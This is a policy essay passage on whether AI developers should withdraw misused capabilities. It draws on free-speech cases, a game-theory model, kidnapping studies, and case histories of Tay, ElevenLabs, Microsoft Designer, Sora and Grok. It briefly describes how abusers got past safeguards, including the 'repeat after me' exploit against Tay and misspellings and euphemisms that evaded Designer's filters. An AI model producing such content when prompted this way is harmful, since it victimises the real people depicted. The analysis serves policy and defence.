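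Mark and Scher's position seems the most convincing for ordinary use. Someone who asks a chatbot to sharpen a letter to a senator is clearly speaking, whether or not the chatbot is. The position works less well for an AI agent that acts for hours on a one-line instruction. Mark and Scher acknowledge this when they discuss users' loss of control over more autonomous systems.

Courts have not decided whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. The judge rejected the defendants' request to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, writing that they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech." The parties later settled. OpenAI has since raised a First Amendment defense against a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University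 shooting that killed her husband (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

A dispute in Minnesota raises this question directly, because the state wants a capability withdrawn because of what users do with it. Since August 1, 2026, a Minnesota law has prohibited developers from letting users "nudify" people, which means making realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photo. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the image tool Grok Imagine, sued to block the law. The state's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the ban regulates a feature of a tool, as a ban on selling lock picks would, and that xAI is not speaking when its users make pictures.

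According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), in September a district judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The order therefore offers no guidance on whether the pictures or the tool count as speech.

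### Where abusers differ from hecklers

None of this determines what a developer should do when the choice is its own. The heckler's veto cases could still be good moral guidance, but only as far as the developer's situation resembles those in the cases.

Stopping a speech gives hecklers what they want, but closing an image tool wouldn't reward most members of a forum that uses it to make degrading pictures, because they want it to keep working. The worry about rewarding bad behavior does apply to illustrators who abuse the tool to get it closed. Closing it is equally unfair to innocent users in both cases, because a political cartoonist loses the tool whatever the abusers wanted.

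Another difference is that an abuser does the harm with the developer's tool, while a heckler can throw a bottle without any help from the speaker. If the police arrest the heckler, the speech can go on safely. Three women told Minnesota legislators about a man they had known and trusted who made sexual images of them and dozens of others. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, testified that he took a family photo from her private Facebook account and targeted more than 80 other women. A developer that keeps such a capability open to everyone keeps supplying the means of abuse, which a city does not do by letting someone speak.

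An AI image generator does much more of the work than a camera or photo editor, which people can also misuse but few would ask the manufacturer to stop selling. The Minnesota attorney general's office stresses that Grok Imagine requires no money, skill or special software and returns a picture in seconds. MPR News reports that the law makes exceptions for cases that require technical or artistic skill. Skill is an imperfect test, since a talented forger can do as much damage as a chatbot. But a tool that does nearly all the work lets far more people do that damage, and its maker has a weaker case for holding only the user responsible for each picture.

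The developer's own conduct matters for the same reason. A developer picks the training data, designs the filters and decides when the product is ready, whereas the civil rights marchers built nothing that their attackers used. SpaceX, which owns xAI, warned investors in its filing for a stock market listing that third parties had used its AI for improper purposes and might do so again. Foreseeing harm can't by itself make a developer responsible, because marchers in the South often foresaw violence too. But a company that foresees harm from its product can change the product, while the marchers could have avoided the violence only by giving up their march.

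This makes a developer more responsible than a speaker, but how much more depends on its choices. If it launched an image tool without obvious safeguards, it has little ground for complaining that abusers forced it to withdraw the tool, and closing the tool until it is fixed may simply be correcting a mistake. If it took reasonable care and a determined group found an obscure way around its safeguards, it is closer to the innocent speaker.

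Developers do not always describe their role the same way. In a suit against Colorado over a different AI law, xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act," according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. In Minnesota, it described Grok Imagine's output as images and videos "that users create." These claims can both be true, because a company can express itself through a model's design without creating every picture. But the more a developer claims the output as its own expression, the harder it is to hold users solely responsible for abuse.

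The biggest difference is who gets hurt. In the street cases, the danger was mostly to the speaker, the crowd and the police, and an offended listener could usually walk away. A woman whose acquaintance turns her photo into pornography never joined any dispute and may not know that the picture exists. Megan Hurley, who also testified in Minnesota, said she had never taken or exchanged nude pictures. She missed two months of work and went into debt while recovering and helping to identify and notify the other women. Free-speech law requires people to tolerate opinions they hate, but that doesn't justify expecting them to tolerate pornography made from their photos.

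Not all organized abuse has such a victim. When companies use fraudulent accounts to copy a model, they mainly harm its developer, which can decide for itself how much copying to tolerate. If a group makes offensive cartoons of invented characters, the people who object are much more like an offended audience, so the comparison to a heckler's veto is stronger.

### Leaflets, litter and lawful speech

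In another group of Supreme Court cases, the government wants to restrict something lawful because of what other people do with it or do to obtain it. These cases fit most AI misuse better because nobody in them is trying to silence the speaker.

In *Schneider v. State* (1939), the Court struck down city ordinances that tried to prevent litter by banning people from handing out leaflets in the street. Milwaukee police had arrested a man who was distributing handbills about a labor dispute at a meat market, but they did not arrest any of the people who took the handbills and threw them on the ground. Justice Owen Roberts wrote that a city could punish those "who actually throw papers on the streets," and that the cost of cleaning up was a consequence of protecting free speech.

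The parallel with AI is fairly direct. The leaflets correspond to the model's output, the litterers to the abusers, and the cost of street cleaning to the cost of moderation. The reasoning in *Schneider* implies that a developer should pursue the people who misuse the output and accept some expense in doing so. Unlike litter, however, a fake sexual image cannot be cleaned up once it has spread across the internet.

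*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) concerned much more serious harm. Congress had banned sexual images that appeared to show children even when no real child was involved, partly because abusers might use the images to seduce children. The Court struck down that part of the law. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that cartoons, video games and candy can also be used for immoral purposes, yet nobody would expect the government to prohibit them for that reason. He added that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

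But the same law covered innocent photographs of real children altered to look sexual. The challengers had not contested that provision, and Kennedy noted that such pictures affect the interests of real children. *Ashcroft* therefore strongly supports a developer that wants to keep a general drawing tool available, but gives very little support to one that lets users digitally undress real people.

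In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), someone illegally recorded a phone call between two teachers' union officials in Pennsylvania, and a radio host who had played no part in the interception later broadcast the recording. The Court protected the broadcast. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the normal way to deter unlawful conduct is to punish "the person who engages in it." Although nobody had identified the person who made the recording, the Court did not treat the difficulty of catching a wrongdoer as enough reason to silence someone else. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought banning such broadcasts would reduce illegal recording by removing the demand for it.

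Minnesota has followed both approaches. A state law passed about a decade ago punishes people who share private sexual images without consent. In another Techdirt article, Masnick explains that the state's supreme court upheld the law in 2020 because it was narrow. It covered only intentional, nonconsensual sharing and made exceptions for journalism, medicine and education. He considers the new ban on tools far too broad by comparison. Fortune (2026) notes that laws against sexual deepfakes typically penalize the people who make the images, not the companies that make the tools.

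Masnick has a good point about drafting. The new law's definition of "nudify" mentions neither consent nor intent, so it could cover a picture its subject had asked for. But the older approach depends on someone finding the offender, and the attorney general's office cites testimony that more than half of victims don't know who targeted them. The developer may know, or at least have an account name and a payment record, which is a reason to expect more targeted enforcement from it than from a victim or a local police department.

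In some ways a developer is even better placed than a city. Milwaukee could not watch what happened to every handbill, whereas a company that hosts its own model can check each request before answering it. The company can also pay for these checks with revenue from users, so Schauer's complaint about the public cost of protecting speakers has much less force. But a developer can't arrest anyone, and an abuser it bans can open another account, so a developer has less power to deter abuse than the Court assumed cities had in *Schneider*.

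A developer can reasonably follow these cases in acting against misusers before it removes a lawful capability from everyone, but it can't adopt their strong presumption that the capability should stay. Courts developed that presumption to restrain governments, which can fine and imprison people and may use public order as a pretext for silencing critics. When a company drops a feature, users are free to go to a competitor, if there is one. The cases are also about speech, and a working cyberattack program is very different from a handbill, even though both are text.

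### How complaints become a veto

The Supreme Court applied the phrase "heckler's veto" to the internet in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). Congress had made it a crime to send indecent material to someone the sender knew to be under 18. The government argued that this knowledge requirement protected adults' conversations. Justice Stevens replied that anyone who disliked a discussion in a chat room could join it and announce that his 17-year-old child would be present. Everyone else would then have to stop or risk prosecution, so the objector could silence them without threatening violence.

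A few months later, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) raised a similar problem with civil lawsuits. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts with tasteless jokes about the attack and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received many abusive calls, including death threats. He sued AOL, arguing that it took too long to remove the posts after he reported them and failed to stop new ones.

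The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled against Zeran under Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what others post. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson reasoned that if a complaint were enough to make a service liable, anyone who disliked a post could claim it was defamatory, and the service would have to investigate quickly or risk a lawsuit. Removing the post would nearly always be cheaper, so complainants would gain control over lawful speech. In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), the Sixth Circuit called this danger a heckler's veto. The ruling in Zeran's case avoided that danger, but it left him, an innocent victim, with nothing from AOL.

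AI developers may not have the same protection. Section 230 covers information that someone else provides, and a model generates its answers itself, even if a user asked for them. Without that protection, organized attackers could produce harmful output on purpose, report it, and then sue, using the report as evidence that the developer knew about the problem. A careful court might recognize the tactic, but the company would still have to pay for its defense.

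Heavy penalties can have this effect even if nobody plans it. Minnesota's law allows penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. If users make a million attempts to undress someone and the developer's filter stops all but one in 100,000, the ten that get through could bring $5 million in penalties. Before the law took effect, xAI said it would limit its services in Minnesota, and that this would affect satirical images and restored or animated family photographs. The attorney general's office answered that the company could adjust its tool and that any financial harm looked minor. Minnesotans will keep these uses if the filter can be that precise, but if it can't, the cheapest way to comply is to turn off photo editing for the whole state.

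## When does withdrawal reward the attackers?

Withdrawing a capability rewards attackers who wanted it gone and thwarts those who wanted its output. A developer known for withdrawing capabilities quickly can therefore expect more attacks from the first group and fewer from the second. In a simple model, no single level of readiness to withdraw deters both groups, but a high enough chance of punishment can. Studies of kidnapping and of false complaints to social media companies give some evidence that people repeat tactics that work, though neither case closely resembles AI misuse.

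### A simple model

The model is an invented illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real group. Suppose a group is deciding whether to flood an image tool with abusive requests. It would gain S if the developer shut the tool down, and U, the value of the output, if the tool stayed open. The attack would cost it c in time, money and trouble. The group expects the developer to withdraw the tool with probability q, where 0 means never and 1 means always. It attacks when its expected gain exceeds its cost:

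qS + (1 − q)U > c

The left-hand side equals U + q(S − U), so raising q increases the expected gain if S is greater than U and reduces it if U is greater than S. A greater readiness to withdraw therefore encourages the attack exactly when the group values the shutdown more than the output.

In this example, Group A consists of illustrators who want the tool shut down. They value a shutdown at 100 and the output at 5, because they could use a few vile pictures as propaganda. Group B is a forum whose members make degrading pictures of women. They value the output at 60 and a shutdown at 0. Either group gives up 30 to mount an attack.

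| Chance of withdrawal (q) | Group A's expected gain | Group B's expected gain | Who attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 60 | B |
| 0.25 | 28.75 | 45 | B |
| 0.4 | 43 | 36 | A and B |
| 0.5 | 52.5 | 30 | A |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | A |

The illustrators are deterred only if q, the probability that the developer withdraws the capability, is below about 0.26. The forum takes a loss only if q is above 0.5, so no value of q deters both groups. A value between the two thresholds is the worst choice here, because both groups will attack a developer that withdraws in, for example, two cases out of five.

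Suppose the developer can also punish attackers, for instance by banning accounts they have paid for or by suing them. The punishment costs a group 80, and the group expects it with probability p, so an attack now costs 30 + 80p on average. If the developer never withdraws the tool, the illustrators don't attack even without the threat of punishment, and the forum doesn't attack if p is above 0.375. If the developer withdraws the tool half the time, the forum has nothing to gain from attacking, and the illustrators don't attack if p is above about 0.28.

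Punishment works on both groups because neither wants it, but the developer has to catch attackers fairly often. If it catches only one group in ten (p = 0.1), no probability of withdrawal, q, deters both. The lowest p that allows it to deter both is about 0.11, and only if q is close to 0.35. No developer could convince attackers of such an exact figure, and honest users would have about a one-in-three chance of losing the tool whenever an attack happened anyway.

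### What the model leaves out

Some groups want attention, and a shutdown makes news. The 4chan users who competed to get past image filters might have seen a shutdown as a win. If the headlines were worth 40 to the forum, it would gain 60 when the tool stayed open and 40 when it closed. Both gains outweigh the effort of the attack, so even certain withdrawal would not deter the forum.

The forum's members also keep every picture they made before a shutdown, although in the model a shutdown leaves them with nothing. If they collect more than half the value of the output before the developer acts, they still gain overall, even if withdrawal is certain. Withdrawal therefore deters this kind of group only when it is fast. But a developer that acts within hours has little time to find out who is attacking or why.

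Motives are hard to see because the illustrators and the forum may type the same prompts. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) analyzes a similar problem. In its example, a government can't tell whether a terrorist group is moderate or hardline, so it has to make the same offer either way. Moderates would accept a small concession, but they do better if they pose as hardliners and get a large one.

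With AI tools, attackers can fake whichever motive the developer's policy favors. If the developer withdraws only when attackers seem to want the output, the illustrators can pretend to be the forum. If it ignores attackers who seem to want a shutdown, the forum can publish a manifesto against AI art and keep making pictures. A developer therefore gains little by announcing that it will respond according to motive. A rule based on how much harm the output does is harder to cheat, but illustrators who are willing to hurt people can still trigger a withdrawal.

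A developer could instead choose q based on which kind of group it thinks is more common. If it thinks there are ten groups like the forum for every group like the illustrators, a q of 0.6 deters ten groups for every one it encourages to attack. But if that one group attacks, there is a 60% chance that every honest user loses the tool.

Finally, groups have to guess q, and they can base their guess on what other developers have done. Suppose the illustrators put the chance that a large company will withdraw its tool at 0.2. Their expected gain is 24, so they don't attack. Then a small competitor withdraws its own tool after a similar campaign, and they raise their guess to 0.3. Their expected gain rises to 33.5, and they attack the large company. The small company suffers none of the harm from that attack, so it has too little reason to keep its tool available. Sandler and Arce describe a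 related problem among countries, where one country's spending on protection can shift terrorist attacks to another.

### Does giving way to kidnappers lead to more kidnapping?

Economists have used terrorist kidnappings to test whether concessions, such as paying a ransom, releasing prisoners or meeting some other demand, invite more attacks. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) compared three sets of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, which say they make no concessions; the European Union without the UK; and ten countries with a reputation for paying, including France, Germany and Italy. They estimated how much kidnappers' past successes had raised the rate of kidnappings, using a statistical model that allows the underlying rate to jump at certain dates.

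They found that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013, depending on the set of countries. An earlier paper, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), compared the effects of past concessions, violent endings and deaths, and found that past concessions led to the most later kidnappings.

Concession rates differed less than the countries' policies did. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a RAND Corporation review, gives the rates from the 2016 study. Between 2001 and 2013, someone made concessions in 10.7% of cases with American hostages and in 23.8% of cases with hostages from the ten paying countries. The American figure isn't zero partly because families, employers and other governments can pay even when the US government won't.

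New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by contrast, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It used a database of 1,185 Westerners seized by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. Americans were the largest group, at 225, even though their government refuses to pay. Another 148 were Italian, 143 French and 137 British. A 2015 West Point study that Jenkins reviews likewise found little sign that jihadists choose victims by nationality, and they seem to take whichever foreigners they can reach.

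These findings conflict less than they appear to. New America counted hostages, and Americans could top that list simply because many of them are abroad and many groups hate their government. Brandt and colleagues asked whether more Americans would have been taken hostage if the United States had paid ransoms. That is the right question for deterrence, but answering it requires a statistical estimate of something nobody can observe. Jenkins calls their results robust but wants a closer look at other explanations. For example, al Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to seize than Americans.

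Jenkins concludes, while admitting that he is on "soft ground," that the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing them prevents it. Brazil is his clearest example. In September 1969, urban guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador, and the government released 15 prisoners to get him back. It released 40 for the German ambassador the following June and 70 for the Swiss ambassador after his abduction that December. But Uruguay refused to negotiate, and its guerrillas kept kidnapping people, often for publicity. Refusing concessions doesn't prevent kidnappers from getting publicity, just as keeping an AI tool open doesn't stop attackers from making news.

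Kidnappings had declined in both countries by the mid-1970s. Jenkins attributes the decline to the governments, which destroyed the kidnappers' organizations with great brutality. He also points out that ordinary criminal kidnappings are uncommon in the United States, even though families routinely pay ransom, because the police usually catch the kidnappers. In the model's terms, a high p made up for a high q. This is encouraging for targeted enforcement, but AI developers don't have police powers.

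Argentina's government refused to give in to guerrillas' demands, so the guerrillas began kidnapping business executives, whose employers paid. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Similarly, if one AI company refuses to withdraw a capability under pressure, attackers may turn to a competitor that will.

Kidnappers who want a ransom resemble the illustrators because both want the concession itself. Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarizes a 2025 study of West Africa by Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga, who looked at attacks in the 90 days after ransom payments. Attacks became more frequent or more intense after two payments to the jihadist group JNIM, but the researchers had too few cases to generalize. This evidence may exaggerate the effect of giving way to the illustrators, because a ransom can pay for the next attack, while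 closing an image tool gives them no money. It doesn't apply to groups like the forum, which would see a shutdown as a loss.

A closer similarity is that when a government or developer refuses to give in, other people suffer the consequences. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81% of hostages from EU countries other than the UK, but only 25% of American and 33% of British hostages. Jenkins thinks the captors' hostility to the United States explains part of the gap. Even so, a policy that protects possible future hostages can be very bad for current ones. If an AI developer keeps a tool available to avoid rewarding attackers, the people in the pictures suffer much of the harm.

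### False complaints as a weapon

Organizing false complaints to social media companies is closer to the AI case in one respect, because the organizers use a technology company's own rules against someone they want to silence. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls this "mass reporting" and defines it as a coordinated effort to abuse its reporting systems to get accounts or content taken down by mistake.

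Some of these groups are large and political. *Reporting for Duty* (Grossman, Ewald and colleagues, 2020) describes part of a network in Pakistan that urged people to report critics of Islam and of the Pakistani government, and in some cases members of the Ahmadi religious minority. Facebook suspended 453 accounts, 103 pages and 78 groups over the scheme. The groups had 1.1 million member accounts, though nobody knows how many of these filed a false report. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against individual activists and other critics of the government.

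Others do it for money or out of conviction. AlgorithmWatch's *The Insta-mafia* reports on a man who got accounts suspended, took them over and resold them for $20 to $50 each. The Los Angeles Times (2021) interviewed the maker of an automated reporting tool for TikTok, who said he was a 14-year-old in Denmark. He thought the tool did good because he wanted to remove people who spread false information or mocked others. An illustrator who floods an image tool with vile requests might feel equally justified.

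Targets and bystanders often believe that the tactic works. The Los Angeles Times found that many TikTok users think enough reports can bring down a video that breaks no rules. In *Cleaning Up the Streets*, a 2023 interview study of people who report content, a participant described friends and colleagues who had lost their accounts after hateful people reported them for spam. Yet some participants in the study thought that reports rarely lead to removal. In the model, attackers act on what they believe q to be, so a reputation for giving in could attract attacks even if the company seldom gives in.

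The closest parallel comes from Bangladesh. Dismislab's *Send. Unsent. Suspended* examined five journalists and activists who lost their Facebook accounts in May 2026, shortly after strangers sent them messages that broke Meta's rules. A network that supports the country's ousted ruling party claimed credit for a wider campaign of this kind, but Dismislab could not verify the claim or establish exactly what triggered the suspensions. If Dismislab's account is right, the attackers broke the rules themselves so that Meta would punish someone else, a tactic much like the illustrators'.

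*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed experimentally that attackers can make a model's safeguards refuse legitimate users' harmless requests.

These cases show that groups organize to exploit a company's enforcement, but not how often the tactic succeeds or whether success leads to more of it, since investigators mostly learn about the networks they catch. A developer should be harder to manipulate than a social network. Suspending one stranger's account costs Meta almost nothing, and software may make the decision. Closing a popular image tool costs revenue and annoys customers, so senior people will probably discuss it first. An automatic rule that switched off a feature after a set number of complaints would remove that advantage.

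Meta removed the Vietnamese network and kept its own reporting system. Closing the system would have stopped the network from abusing it, but would also have deprived people with real complaints of their main way to get help.

### Promising in advance not to give way

Since q is a belief, a developer can try to change it before anyone attacks. It could announce that organized abuse alone will not make it withdraw a capability. If the illustrators believe this, they have no reason to begin, and the developer gives up nothing by keeping its promise. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used game theory to work out when a government would want to commit itself in this way.

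Sandler and Arce explain that such a pledge works only under demanding conditions. Attackers must believe it, and they must gain nothing except through a concession. The government must also know in advance how much it could lose by refusing, and spend enough on protection to make attacks fail. Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these conditions holds in practice. For a developer, the condition about gains fails if a group wants the output itself. A promise never to withdraw sets q at zero, where the forum gains most, so the promise needs a credible threat of punishment.

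The more familiar objection is that nobody will keep the promise once the harm is bad enough. Suppose withdrawing a tool would do 200 units of harm to its honest users. The developer will keep its word if the abuse threatens to do 50 units of further harm, but will close the tool if it threatens to do 500. Attackers can foresee this, so they don't believe the promise, and the illustrators have a reason to make the abuse worse. Economists call such a promise time inconsistent, because it is sensible to make but not to keep. The United States, which had publicly refused to make concessions to terrorists since 1973, secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to win the release of hostages in Lebanon. Jenkins notes that kidnappers there took more people while the deals were under way.

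At the end of August 2022, Prince and Starzak explained in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* why Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from cyberattacks, would not drop customers from its security services just because their content was vile. It had dropped the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer in 2017 and the forum 8chan in 2019. Afterward, they wrote, Cloudflare saw a "dramatic increase" in attempts by authoritarian regimes to make it drop human rights organizations, often quoting the company's own justifications.

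Days later Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organized harassment of transgender people and others. Clara Sorrenti, one of the forum's targets, had been campaigning for Cloudflare to do so. Fortune's *Anti-trans stalkers on harassment site Kiwi Farms got so bad* (2022) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, cited an "immediate threat to human life" after threats escalated over 48 hours. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, he denied that the pressure campaign was the reason.

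Cloudflare cut off one customer and kept its service for everyone else, which was closer to targeted enforcement than to withdrawing a capability. It also didn't reward the harassers, who wanted their site online. Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong*, written before the reversal, argued that the earlier terminations had pushed The Daily Stormer and 8chan out of the mainstream. A concession could instead encourage third parties with their own lists of sites to remove. Prince and Starzak were defending a policy and gave no figures, but they reported firsthand that outsiders notice when a technology company gives way and try to use the precedent.

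Sandler and Arce say that a government would need something like a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment to stop it from breaking its pledge. A developer shouldn't imitate this by promising customers large refunds if it ever withdrew the tool, because the refunds would also punish it for protecting victims from serious harm. Attackers won't believe an absolute promise never to withdraw the tool, and the developer shouldn't keep that promise when the harm is serious.

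A narrower promise is easier to believe because keeping it would not require the developer to abandon victims of severe harm. The developer could say that it will ignore the number of complaints, press coverage and any demands, and will withdraw a capability only when the likely harm is severe. It could also promise to reopen the tool once it has fixed the problem. If a week's closure is worth only 20 to the illustrators, they can't recover the 30 they spend on an attack, even if the closure is certain. But the forum can wait a week for the tool to reopen, so the fix has to work.

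If the developer published an exact threshold for severe harm, the illustrators would know how much harm they had to cause to force a shutdown. The threshold could still deter them if reaching it took more effort than a shutdown was worth to them. But the forum's members could keep making pictures that fall just below it, and the developer would have to stop them some other way.

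## What happened when developers withdrew chat, voice and image features?

In the best-known cases, from Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 to xAI's Grok in 2026, most abusers wanted pictures, recordings or attention, and there is little sign that they wanted the feature closed. Withdrawing the feature usually reduced abuse on the product itself, but often only after users had made and spread what they wanted. In most cases, withdrawal also repaired a weakness that the developer could have fixed before launch.

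### Three early cases

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated how a teenager talks, on Twitter in March 2016. Users of 4chan and other forums urged one another to get racist and sexist posts out of it. One method was to write "repeat after me," which made Tay post whatever came next. Most of these users seem to have wanted to amuse themselves and embarrass Microsoft. The company took Tay offline after about sixteen hours. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed a coordinated attack but admitted that the company had made "a critical oversight" in its preparations. A week after the launch, Tay briefly reappeared by accident, posted more nonsense and went offline permanently. Microsoft released a more cautious chatbot, Zo, that December.

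ElevenLabs, a synthetic speech startup, released a test version of its voice-cloning tool in January 2023. Within days, 4chan users were sharing clips of cloned celebrity voices reading hateful text, including an imitation of the actress Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf*. ElevenLabs considered closing the tool and checking every cloning request by hand, but about a week after the launch it limited cloning to paying customers.

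ElevenLabs's payment requirement did not stop all abuse. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the recording said he had used ElevenLabs and spent a dollar. ElevenLabs suspended the account after the calls had gone out.

The sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread that month came from the 4chan contests described earlier and from a group on the messaging app Telegram. According to the technology news site 404 Media, members of the Telegram group recommended Microsoft's image generator, Designer. They got past its filters by misspelling names and by describing sexual scenes without sexual words. Both groups wanted the pictures, but many of the 4chan players also wanted to win the contests. Microsoft tightened the filters within days of the images going viral and kept the tool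 available.

The prompts that 404 Media had reported then stopped working. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the explicit images, so it is unclear how many of them were made with Designer. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, said he had warned the company in December about a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model that Designer used. OpenAI replied that his technique did not get past its safeguards.

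### Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora

OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video app on September 30, 2025. Users needed a living person's permission to put them in a video, but could depict historical figures freely. Some users made mocking videos of Martin Luther King Jr., including one in which he made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. Nobody is known to have organized these users, who probably wanted laughs and views. King's daughter Bernice publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father.

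On October 16, sixteen days after the Sora app launched, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused depictions of him. OpenAI said there were strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others used their likeness. It let representatives of recently deceased people ask for the same treatment. The pause applied only to King, and it stopped respectful videos of him on Sora, such as a history teacher's, as well as insulting ones.

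### How the Grok requests spread

Grok's case is much larger and better documented. X, Elon Musk's social network, has a public Grok account that takes requests. In December 2025, a user could tag the account in a reply to someone's photo and ask for a change, and the account would post the altered picture publicly underneath.

The requests for sexual images seem to have started with people altering pictures of themselves. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X* cites an analysis by Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content. Copyleaks found that adult performers had asked Grok for sexualized versions of their own photos as advertising. Almost immediately, other users began typing the same prompts under photos of women who had not consented.

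Nobody seems to have organized this the way 4chan users organized their contests. The requests were still organized abuse in a loose sense, because people shared methods and often targets. Every successful prompt was public, so anyone who saw one could copy it. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, describes several users making requests about the same girl under one post. One asked for a bikini, another for an SS uniform and another for an explicit sexual pose, and Grok produced all three.

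The users wanted the pictures, and many also wanted an audience. Bouchaud found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all to other people's posts. On January 3, one user made about 50 sexualized images of women in offices and on video calls, according to Copyleaks' *Nonconsensual Image Manipulation via Grok Continues*. The user tagged one of the women so that she would see them, and she later deleted her account. A private image generator could have made the pictures but would not have delivered them to her and her colleagues.

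The requests had grown throughout December, but they rose most sharply after December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days beginning that day, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. Musk's post probably accounts for some of this fourteenfold increase, although news coverage and imitation would have added to it.

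### Counting the images

Four groups of researchers tried to measure how many of the pictures were sexual. Their results differ because they used different dates and definitions.

Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and, separately, 20,000 images that Grok had made between December 25 and January 1. An AI model judged who appeared in each image and what they were wearing. In 53% of the images, someone was in "minimal attire," such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got similar proportions. The image sample ended just as the surge began, so it mostly covers the period before the peak.

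Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyze 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model identified images that included women, the other judged whether those images were sexual, and reporters checked a selection. The team conservatively estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized pictures of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 images from the eleven days beginning December 29. It counted 12,995 as sexualized and scaled this up to about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This is higher than The New York Times' separate estimate, partly because CCDH included men and children and covered two more days. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on X, and a court dismissed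 the suit, though an appeal was pending. The Times' estimate is useful because it doesn't depend on CCDH's judgment.

The sample included 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Allowing for sampling error alone, the total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty.

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher who watched Grok's account for 24 hours, recorded the highest rate. Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* that Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, 85% of everything the account produced. Five leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 an hour over the same period.

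None of these figures is a count of victims. SpaceDaily noted that CCDH did not report how many of the images were made without consent, and some certainly came from people altering their own pictures. One woman could appear in dozens of images. Bouchaud found that only 6% of the images showed recognizable public figures, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

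### The limit to paying users

X first responded on the night of January 8 by limiting Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, a crude form of tiered access. Musk had warned a few days earlier that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X argued that having subscribers' billing details would help it hold individual abusers accountable.

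The limit came eight days after Musk's bikini picture, under pressure from European authorities. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, had contacted X on January 5 and given it until January 9 to explain what it was doing to protect users (Ofcom, 2026). By then France had opened an investigation and the European Commission had ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok.

The number of images fell considerably after the limit, as Conger and colleagues found, but some users could still make them. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users, who mostly pay for that status, made 22% of Grok's images before the limit and virtually all of them afterward. If those users kept making images at the same rate, the total would have dropped by 78%. The remaining 22% of Oh's count would still be nearly 1,500 sexualized images an hour, many times the average for the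 deepfake sites.

Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Nolan he doubted that payment would identify many abusers, because people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. He added that a billing record helps only after someone has made the picture. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. In her view, the change put the burden on victims to report each abuser and on the police to find them.

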